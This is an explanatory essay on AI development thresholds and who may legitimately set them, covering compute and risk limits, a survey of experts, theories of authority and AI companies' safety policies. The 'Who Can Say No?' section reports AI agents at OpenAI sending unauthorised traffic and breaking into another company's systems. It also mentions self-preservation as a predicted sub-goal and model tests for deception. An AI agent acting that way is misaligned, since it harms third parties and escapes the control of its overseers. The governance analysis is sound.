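# Who sets AI development thresholds: the legitimacy, accountability and independence of review bodies

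## What AI thresholds are and which judgments they contain

An AI threshold is a stated limit that, when crossed, creates a duty for the company developing an AI model. The company may have to notify a government, test the model further, add safeguards or stop work. Some thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train the model, others on what the model can do in tests, and others on the probability and severity of the harm it could cause.

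*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, dates the first compute threshold to October 2023. That threshold was part of a US executive order, since revoked, on reporting very large training runs. The European Union set a lower threshold in its AI Act in 2024. That year, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set out their own thresholds for severe risks.

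The bodies that set AI thresholds, or want to, include legislatures, regulators, AI companies, technical committees and self-appointed groups of experts. Developers must meet the duties that a threshold triggers, while the public bears any risk that remains below it. Setting a single threshold involves several decisions, and how far expertise can justify a body's claim to make them depends on what kind of decision each one is.

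*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule with three parts: a quantity, a value to compare it with, and extra scrutiny for whoever exceeds that value. Two governments can both measure computation but choose different values. Even if they choose the same value, one can ask for a report while the other forbids the project.

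### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, chips perform a vast number of additions and multiplications to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output fits the training data. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one calculation on numbers with a movable decimal point. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, whereas FLOP per second measures the speed of the chips. They favour compute as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which cannot pay for training runs that cost millions of dollars.

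Compute is a weaker guide to danger. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, an AI developer with an interest in the rules, lists ways to make a model more capable without more training compute, such as cleaner data and better algorithms. In one of its examples, a version of Meta's Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon, a model with 180 billion. The example supports the point only in part, because it compares the models' sizes rather than their training compute, and a small model can train on far more text than a large one. Developers can also use more computation after training, by letting a model reason for longer or try several answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design and perhaps only 10^24 in another that compensates with more computation while answering. None of the compute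 rules it examined attaches a duty to that later computation.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that capability thresholds are the most common kind in AI companies' safety policies. Its example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testers look for such abilities using standard question sets, deliberate attempts to draw out harmful output, and trials of how much the model improves a person's performance. Test results come later than a compute estimate because a model must exist before anyone can test it. Some writers use "red line" only for a capability that they consider unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

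A risk threshold sets the probability above which a given level of harm is unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Aviation regulators could base such figures on long records of failures, but AI has no comparable record. The Frontier Model Forum adds that AI may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

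Koessler and colleagues propose a different use for each kind of threshold. Compute thresholds identify the models that need closer scrutiny. A risk threshold sets the acceptable level of harm. Analysts then trace how a model could cause that harm and look for the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Developers test for that capability and apply safeguards if they find it. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform release decisions but not determine them, because the estimates are still unreliable.

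### A worked example

Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words into which developers cut text. A common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Producing the model's output takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. For Llama 3.1, the total is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This agrees with the developers' own figure, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists. It is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53.

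The EU presumes that a model of this size poses systemic risk. Its provider must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, according to the summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The same training run falls below California's threshold.

Proposals for international agreements differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which set a limit on training compute that no developer may exceed. These limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Llama 3.1's training run would have been illegal under two of these proposals and subject to licensing or monitoring under the other two. At the strict end, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets its limit slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. The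 paper says it would be preferable to limit training by what the resulting system can do.

All these rules and proposals measure the same thing in the same unit, but they set different thresholds because they reflect different judgments about how dangerous such models are, how much danger is tolerable, and what a threshold is for.

### Technical questions and value judgments

Evidence can answer the technical questions, or at least narrow them. Bommasani and colleagues judge a measure by when its value becomes known, whether people agree on how to take it, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on timing and fairly well on method, although Cohere points to unresolved questions about which operations to count. It does worst on outside checking. Both inputs to the Llama calculation come from Meta, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no regime with an independent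 technical way to confirm a reported total. Bommasani and colleagues warn, from experience with an earlier AI rule in New York, that a policy can fail when companies alone decide whether it applies to them.

Deciding how much risk to accept requires value judgments. Koessler and colleagues name three trade-offs that any risk threshold must resolve: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. They imagine a company whose release of a model adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Even if every specialist accepted that figure, people could still disagree about whether faster medical research is worth the added danger, and whether a company that profits from the release may impose that danger on people who will never use the product. Expertise in pathogens or machine learning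 gives specialists no greater authority than anyone else on either question.

Older industries have had to make judgments of this kind. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter risk limits for places with vulnerable people, such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Accident statistics can show who is more exposed, but the decision to give those people more protection rests on a view of fairness. Setting a simple compute threshold involves a similar choice. If the threshold is too low, regulators spend time on harmless models and developers pay for needless reviews, while if it is too high, a dangerous model may escape notice. Someone has to decide how many needless reviews to accept to avoid missing one dangerous model.

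Experts also disagree about the facts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts who fell into two groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with different goals will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. Because experts are so divided, whoever picks the members of an expert panel can strongly influence its conclusions. Better evidence might eventually resolve the disagreement about facts, but it would not resolve the disagreement over who should bear how much risk.

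Researchers can measure the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, but a limit derived from those risks is hard to apply to AI. A driver chooses the trip and benefits from it, while a person exposed to an engineered disease neither chose the exposure nor benefits from it. Cost-benefit analysis also depends on a value judgment, since the analyst must first decide what a death or a lost cure is worth. The public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute usefully, which is a good reason for specialists to produce and explain the estimates, but not for them to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

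The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes that setting risk thresholds will involve difficult discussion among many parties about "normative tradeoffs". Koessler and colleagues go further and call regulators "the most legitimate actors" for the task. That claim depends on a theory of rightful authority.

In the meantime, companies make the judgment themselves, often without stating it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover written policies, which may differ from what companies do, and some policies have changed since.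 But even if a company states no risk tolerance, its choice of safeguards implies one, and outsiders cannot easily see it or notice when the company starts accepting more risk.

### What the Oxford survey found

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* as the first on the subject. The team came from the OECD's AI policy observatory, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In September and October 2024 they invited 268 members of the OECD's expert network, which spans government, business, universities and civil society, and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 took part, rating up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation, with six open questions on the OECD's website, drew 45 participants.

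Participants gave the highest score, 1.56, to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. They also wanted thresholds that authorities can enforce (1.46) and that are updated periodically (1.47), and they preferred several kinds with different roles to a single measure (1.13). The average scores on who should set the thresholds were as follows.

| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
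|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement about panels did not specify who would choose their members, although whoever did so would hold much of the power. When asked whose input should count, participants put academic and research institutions first (1.43), ahead of the people most affected by the risks (1.04), and the general public last (0.66). The participants were invited experts, so this order may be expected.

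Participants were most divided over compute thresholds. Those from the private sector tended to reject using compute to select models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79), although the two groups were unevenly represented. The average response was exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release.

Conflicts of interest scored highest among the difficulties, at 1.54, the second-highest score in the whole survey. The concern that companies may play down risks, deliberately or not, to stay under a threshold came next (1.44). Participants also pointed to the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk (1.23), the limits of current model tests (1.21) and Goodhart's law (1.20), the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim at it.

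The paper describes its results as suggestive. Respondents were never asked directly whether thresholds are the right tool, and the format may have implied that they are. Their answers also predate California's law and two years of more capable models. Still, better measuring tools alone would not remove the strongest worries, which concern who does the measuring and what they stand to gain.

### Five terms for judging a body

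A **standard** is a technical rule that others adopt by choice, by contract or because a law refers to it. A **regulation** is a rule that a public authority makes binding and can enforce. A standard can become a regulation when a law requires compliance with it.

**Legitimacy** is the right to make rules for others. A body may have the power to impose rules, or be thought to have the right to, without having that right. **Accountability** is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. **Independence** is freedom from control by those with a stake in the decision, whether through money, appointment or access.

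A body can have some of these qualities without having all of them, as the group behind *The California Report* shows. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked three senior figures from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to advise on the governance of AI. They and their co-authors say they worked independently. They published a draft, received more than 60 comments and advised against relying on training compute alone, but took no side on any bill. They had no right to set a threshold, which stayed with the state's elected lawmakers and governor, whom voters can remove. Those officials, however, govern a state that is home to many of the leading AI companies and has an interest in their success.

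The scholars also had little accountability, since nobody could do much to penalize them for poor advice. This did limited harm because officials could ignore it. If a group with the same composition set numbers that bound developers directly, it would need better rules on who could overrule it.

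## Arguments about who may set limits for others

Suppose that nine specialists in machine learning and biosecurity form a committee, choose their own successors and announce a capability threshold that no AI company may cross. Suppose also that they are right that models below the threshold are tolerably safe and models above it are not. Philosophers disagree about whether developers would then have a duty to obey. Some think the committee's knowledge could be enough to create that duty, while others think it would require something more, even if the committee's knowledge were perfect.

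### The case for rule by those who know

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the committee its best support. He argues that an authority is justified when people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains two related ideas: an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them, and those people should let the directive replace their own weighing of those reasons rather than add to it. For instance, a taxpayer already has reason to contribute a fair share to public goods, and tax law settles how much.

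AI developers already have strong reason not to expose strangers to a serious risk of death. But they are poorly placed to judge when they are doing so, because a company that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it. If the committee judges the danger more accurately, a developer will act more consistently with the reasons it already has by following the committee's limit. On Raz's view, the committee then has authority over that developer, no matter who appointed the committee.

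On Raz's account, a committee's legitimacy depends on what people are likely to achieve by treating its directives as binding, so setting one correct limit is not enough. Developers must also be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the committee is legitimate, and Placani criticises the account for this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The condition is hard to meet for AI because experts are so divided and there is no accident record to check the committee's forecasts against.

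Raz's test also applies to each person separately. Only those who would do better by obeying have to obey, so a leading laboratory could claim an exemption by arguing that it understands its own models better than the committee does. Outsiders without access to the laboratory's tests would struggle to refute that. Raz also regarded the ability to coordinate people as a major source of political authority. A developer that respects a limit while its rivals ignore it may fall behind without making anyone safer. Any single developer therefore has little reason to comply with the committee's limit until enough others do, and the committee cannot secure their compliance just by being correct.

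Critics say that Raz's test counts some authorities as legitimate when they are not. Stephen Darwall imagines a client who would make more money by following a financial adviser's every instruction, but who still owes the adviser no obedience. Raz's defenders can reply that people are free not to pursue money. This reply supports the committee's authority, since developers are not free to endanger others. Thomas Christiano's example is harder to answer. George, an opponent of the Nazis, agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he is so incompetent that production will slow down. He serves his own reasons best by following their orders, yet it seems perverse to say that the Nazis have rightful authority over him.

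Nathan Adams repairs the theory by also requiring the authority to be sufficiently trustworthy and to accept responsibility for changing what other people have to do. An accurate limit from the committee is then no longer enough. Developers would also need to know how the committee handles its members' conflicts of interest and its own mistakes.

### Being right and being in charge

*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of the philosopher David Estlund, sets out the argument for rule by experts in three steps: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. Many democrats reject one of the first two steps, but Estlund rejects the third. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), Estlund compares the expert to a doctor, whose right to treat a patient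 comes mainly from the patient's consent and not from medical skill. Most people have never consented to their governments, so a government needs some other basis for its authority, and Estlund argues that expertise alone cannot provide it.

Estlund proposes that a justification for political power must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. The views of crazy or vicious people do not qualify, but many mistaken views do. Even if the pope knew God's will, Estlund says, it would not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) adds that citizens can reasonably suspect an educated group of sharing some trait that distorts its moral judgment, even if they cannot say which trait it is. AI specialists may share employers, funders and a professional interest in the technology, so citizens could easily identify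 a possible one.

Estlund would therefore deny the committee authority even though its limit is correct. His model of a body that does have authority is a jury. A jailer must respect a verdict even if the jury got it wrong, because trials tend to reach the right answer and people with very different outlooks can accept them as a way of deciding. A vigilante who punishes someone acts wrongly even if that person is guilty. Comparing the committee to a vigilante is harsh if it only publishes a number, but the comparison fits if it can get that number enforced. The jury model also implies that a properly constituted body could bind developers with a limit that is somewhat wrong, which technical experts may dislike.

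The economist Bryan Caplan, replying in the same exchange at Cato Unbound (2006), said that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He thought Estlund's acceptability test came close to a circular defence of democracy. When the test is applied to AI, much depends on whose objections count. Some people think that any limit on AI development does more harm than good. If that view is qualified, few limits could pass Estlund's test unless the people who hold it accepted the procedure that produced the limits. If the view is not qualified, someone other than the committee should have to explain why.

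*Authority and Expertise* resists rule by experts without using Estlund's test. It argues that experts' authority is meant to make up for other people's unreliability, so it is justified only if obeying the experts does not bring back very similar problems. Developers are unreliable judges of their own models mainly because they profit from them. The case for a review committee's authority therefore depends partly on its independence, because a committee that relied on the same developers for money or data could have the same bias, and obeying it would solve little.

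Jeffrey defends a limited form of expert rule, in which specialised institutions handle urgent problems but issue directives that leave citizens several workable options. A threshold body could adapt this idea by publishing several possible limits, with the expected harms and costs of each, and letting elected officials choose. The experts would still have considerable power, because they would decide which options to offer.

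### Participation, procedure and results

In work on the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished "input" legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in a decision, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process in between. A threshold body would earn input legitimacy by giving the public or its representatives a part in choosing the limit, and output legitimacy by preventing serious harm at a reasonable cost. It would earn throughput legitimacy by publishing its evidence, answering objections and explaining its revisions.

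The imaginary committee's good results are assumed in the example, but a real committee would find it hard to demonstrate good results. If ten years pass without an AI catastrophe, the limit may have worked, or it may have been far too lax and the world was lucky. Results are therefore weak evidence of legitimacy for any body that guards against rare disasters. Such a body has to rely more on participation and procedure, which outsiders can examine straight away.

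Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are not democratic and nobody agreed to them in free and fair conditions. This kind of legitimacy could justify listening to a competent committee and not obstructing it, but it is a weaker basis for letting the committee decide how much risk other people must accept.

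Koessler and colleagues' claim that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds makes more sense in these terms. A regulator may know less about a model than its developer does, but it acts under a law that voters can change through their representatives. The claim is less convincing when applied to people abroad, who have no vote in the regulator's country.

### Institutions that operate across borders

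Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, developed a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. They argue that a legitimate institution gives people some reason to follow its rules, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. Buchanan and Keohane do not require an institution to be fully just, partly because people disagree about justice and partly because progress towards it requires working institutions.

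Buchanan and Keohane reject three simple tests of an international institution's legitimacy. The first is the consent of all states, which they reject because many governments are undemocratic and have no legitimacy to pass on. The second is the consent of democratic states. They strongly presume that an institution without this consent is illegitimate, and they hold that the consent must be continuing, which states might show by periodically reaffirming a treaty. They do not consider it sufficient, because a weak country may have no practical alternative to joining, officials make many decisions far from any voter's influence, and democracies tend to neglect the interests of foreigners. The third test is a democracy in which everyone in the world has an equal say, which is not currently possible because no political structure or shared public debate exists to support it.

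Their own standard adds three requirements. An institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights. It must offer a comparative benefit, meaning that it does more good than the feasible alternatives would. It must have integrity, meaning that its conduct does not depart badly from its stated procedures and goals. People outside the institution must also be able to question its goals and press for changes to them.

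A self-appointed AI committee would best meet the standard of comparative benefit, at least while the alternative is no limit at all. Its case would weaken once a public regulator could do the same work. The integrity requirement would count against any body, private or public, that announced a firm limit and then moved it whenever a favoured company came close to it. The committee has no democratic consent. Buchanan and Keohane wrote about institutions whose design and major actions need the agreement of states, so a private group that wanted to set limits for the world would start with less consent than any of their examples.

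A national regulator would have its own country's consent but could still lack the consent of people elsewhere who are affected by its decisions. They bear part of the extra risk if its threshold is lax, and may wait longer for useful products if it is strict. In either case, voters in the regulator's own country may see no reason to object.

### A say for everyone affected

A common democratic principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This explains why the residents of a valley should be heard before anyone builds a dam above it, and why the shareholders of the company building it should not decide alone. The principle is much harder to apply to an AI threshold, which affects almost everyone, helping some people and harming others. A model that helps someone make a contagious pathogen could endanger people anywhere, and a limit that delays a medical discovery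 could lead to deaths just as widespread.

The people a threshold affects depend partly on where it is set, so nobody can list all the voters before the decision. Some people also have far more at stake than others. A hospital patient waiting for a new drug and an engineer whose project would stop both have stronger claims than someone with a faint interest in the outcome, but equal votes would give all three the same say. Weighting votes by stakes would require someone to measure the stakes, which is itself a contested judgment.

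One response is to let people challenge decisions instead of voting on each one. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that public contestability is crucial for companies' governance to align AI with the public interest, because people disagree about what that interest requires. A threshold body could publish a draft limit, accept objections from any country and answer them in writing, and an outside panel could send the draft back. This is far more practical than a world vote, although well-funded companies would find it easier to object than villagers.

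Another response is to let a sample of citizens speak for the rest. Members of a citizens' assembly, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* notes that technology leaders keep saying "we" must decide AI's future, and it offers a plan to include the public. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists efforts already under way, including one in a US county (the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI) and two in US states (Utah's Common Ground Panels and Engaged California). An international threshold would need a much broader sample and some commitment from the body in charge to act on the assembly's recommendations.

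Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that any arrangement for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Austin begins with a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make this judgment about acceptable risk. The article is equally critical of US officials who deal with the companies in private, and of the standards authority that three AI companies are planning.

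The polls that Austin cites show that Americans favour more restraint. In one, 57% wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards are put in place. In another, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. These figures are good evidence that the public does not share the companies' priorities. They are weaker evidence for public representation, because a person can want independent standards and be content for specialists to write them. The polls also do not show how much risk people would accept in exchange for particular benefits, or what people outside the United States think.

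### Acting before a proper body exists

Organising representation takes time, and AI developers may not wait for it. Supporters of an imperfect body can argue that a limit set by nine unelected specialists this year would prevent more harm than one set by a treaty organisation in ten years. This argument has a basis in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls functionalist theories, which hold that some goals are urgent enough to justify authority without the consent of those under it. Preventing mass deaths would be a strong candidate for such a goal.

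*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of harm from delay. Engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. By then the agents had broken into parts of another company's systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend starting with a small measure that one laboratory could take alone, such as publishing who has the power to stop a project, and adding contracts and laws later. They examined fifty older safeguards and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Before the United States had a central bank, for example, New York's banks inspected one another through their clearing house and could expel a member that failed. Legislation later took over the task.

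The fifty cases are encouraging, but they include only safeguards that lasted long enough to be worth listing. A fair test would also count the partial measures that achieved nothing and those that helped an industry delay stronger rules. The history also supports modest first steps, such as a laboratory publishing its own chain of command, better than it supports a powerful emergency committee that could halt projects. Such a committee would impose a great deal on others, while a laboratory's publication of its own chain of command imposes nothing on them.

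Opponents of emergency bodies reply that temporary powers tend to last. People who hold them can usually find a reason to keep them, and often also judge whether the emergency is over. A common safeguard is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it, but such clauses can fail. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

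Even so, an expiry date forces a public decision that might otherwise never happen. For an AI committee, it would work best if the powers lapsed unless another body, such as a legislature, voted to renew them. The committee could also be required to publish what its limit had stopped and what was lost as a result, so that the vote was not based on fear alone. If the founders of an emergency body refuse such terms, that is a reason to doubt that they mean it to be temporary.

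### Accountability to whom

A renewal vote makes a body answer to whoever granted its powers, who may not be the people its decisions affect. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, writing about world politics, distinguish between accountability to those who delegated power, as when a chief executive answers to a board, and accountability to the people affected by how that power is used. A company can be strict about the first and neglect the second. Its directors may dismiss an executive for losing money on a cautious release, but members of the public endangered by a reckless release have no such power.

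A duty to explain decisions is worth little if nobody can see what the power-holder does. According to Rost's summary in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the political scientist Mark Bovens treats such observation as a separate condition of accountability, alongside justification and consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a record naming whoever approved an AI release is not enough if it cannot lead to consequences for that person or a change to the decision.

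AI governance involves a long chain of delegation, in which society relies on governments, governments rely on laboratories, and boards rely on executives. At each step, the people doing the work may know more than those who depend on them. A self-appointed committee is outside this chain. Nobody delegated power to it, so nobody can take that power back, and its funders may be the only people with any control over it. It could partly make up for this by answering to the people its limits affect, but to do that it would have to give an outside body real power over its decisions, such as the power to suspend a limit or remove a member.

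### Scoring the voluntary commitments

AI companies set their own thresholds for today's most capable models. Rost compared these voluntary commitments with five other arrangements, rating each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six criteria: legitimacy, accountability, outside power to correct or halt a system, affected people's power to contest decisions, whether authority sits at the right level of government, and resilience under stress. Rost included the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) because people often propose it as a model for governing AI. Four of the six sets of ratings appear below, with a count across all six.

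| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Outside correction | Power to contest | Strained or failing, of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | 3 |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | 3 |
| IAEA nuclear safeguards | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | 2 |
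| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | 4 |
| Voluntary company commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | 6 |

The voluntary commitments also failed on resilience, their fourth failure. Rost's evidence includes a change Anthropic made to its safety policy in May 2025. Outside observers thought it weakened several commitments, but no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. The medical-device regulator, by contrast, can recall a product or withdraw its authorisation.

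Rost acknowledges the method's limits. One person, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, devised the framework and gave all the ratings. Rost describes three of the 36 ratings as borderline. The sample cannot show whether oversight is weaker because the AI systems are more capable or because the institutions are newer and less well designed. Without the voluntary commitments, the counts for the remaining AI arrangements are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which are too few and too uneven to establish a trend.

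The scoring rules raise further doubts. An arrangement fails on legitimacy if private actors exercise something like government authority without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected, so company commitments were almost certain to fail, however carefully they were written. Several of the failures have the same cause, the lack of any outside body with power over the companies, so they should not count as separate findings. The ratings for outside correction are also hard to reconcile. The UK institute fails because it cannot compel a laboratory to do anything, while the voluntary commitments receive the milder rating because laboratories can correct themselves, even though that is not outside correction.

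The totals therefore deserve little weight, but the central observation about the companies does not depend on them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which should help outsiders see what the companies are doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that evaluators with that access still cannot stop anything, and that they know of no laboratory that has named anyone outside the company who can.

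## Review bodies created by AI companies

Each of the largest AI companies has a written policy that sets its capability thresholds and gives particular people the power to act on them. Several now also want a review body above the level of a single firm, with less government oversight than they first proposed.

### Who decides inside the company

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safe enough to release. They also propose changes to the policy, including its thresholds. The board of directors approves these changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of the board. The trust cannot veto a new threshold, but the directors it appoints have reason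 to consider its advice.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on a model, and any proposed change to the framework, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision. The board's safety and security committee can demand information, and the board can reverse the decision. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change.

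Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". When a model comes close to one, staff write a response plan, and councils of senior people inside Google review it. One of these councils must accept the safety argument before Google releases the model. Google DeepMind's framework is less specific about who must approve changes to the levels.

At all three companies, executives, internal councils or the board can stop a release, while outside testers only supply evidence. Most of the people who can stop a release are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

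### How Anthropic changed its own limit

In its first policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that commitment in a complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026. It would now hold back a dangerous model only if the company had a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the old commitment, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and to have outsiders review some of the reports.

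Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. A single company might not be able to build some of the safeguards planned for future models, such as protection against theft by the most capable states. Governments had not passed the laws that Anthropic had hoped its example would encourage. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, which could make everyone less safe.

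The last argument, that any limit on a single developer faces a coordination problem, has some force. But it makes a limit meant to address danger depend on the competition. The closer the race, the less the policy restrains anyone, and a close race is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, had seen an early draft of the policy. He told *Time* that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

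The procedure can also be criticised. When Anthropic found its limit hard to keep, its executives proposed a weaker one and its own board approved it. Outsiders had no way to contest the decision, as with the company's policy change of May 2025. In the company's defence, it announced the change openly, and a promise its leaders no longer expected to keep would have falsely reassured the public.

Nine months later, Anthropic raised the safety and security standards that it must meet before training its next model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training from November 2026 to January 2027 and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading US companies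 are often only a few months apart.

The delay is evidence against the view that companies only loosen their limits. It also shows that a company can briefly slow down on its own, although six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause in the old policy. But the people who chose the delay could have ended it early without asking anyone outside the company. Amodei himself wants a law that would let regulators block both the training and the release of a model.

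### The Hassabis proposal, step by step

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States create one body to test the most capable models from every developer. He based the plan, set out in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of US brokerage firms, which works under federal supervision.

The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said independent members would hold a majority, industry and government would also have seats, and the body would answer to the US government. He left open who would appoint the members. Industry would provide most of the money, because the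 body would need expensive specialists and enough computing power for large tests.

The body would then decide which models to review by choosing a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and a minimum score. A model that reached the score would count as "frontier-class" and its developer as a "frontier lab". By setting this capability threshold, the body would also decide which companies fall under its authority. The threshold would apply regardless of a model's country of origin or whether its developer had published it, but weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Hassabis expects companies to value the frontier label for its prestige. That may be true while review is voluntary, but once a failed review could keep a product off the market, some developers would have a reason to score just below the threshold.

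The reviews would test a model's abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biology, and look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. The body would update the tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and drop those that had become too easy. It would at first develop the tests in consultation with the laboratories, and later write secret tests of its own so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Quarterly revision would suit a fast-moving technology better than most legislation does, but it would leave little time for outsiders to object to a change, and the proposal includes no procedure for objections.

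At first, laboratories would share models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release". Because 30 days is a maximum, a laboratory that shared a model two days before release would also comply. A review before release would also miss dangers that arise earlier, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents during internal training and testing.

The next step would require a frontier model to pass the tests before its developer could sell it in the United States, once the tests had proved "effective and robust". Only a law or a government order could impose that requirement on unwilling companies, and Hassabis did not say who would decide whether the tests were ready. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier laboratories if the danger became serious enough. This would be its greatest power, but the proposal covers it in only part of a sentence and does not specify a trigger, a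 voting rule or an appeal process.

### From a supervised body to a private one

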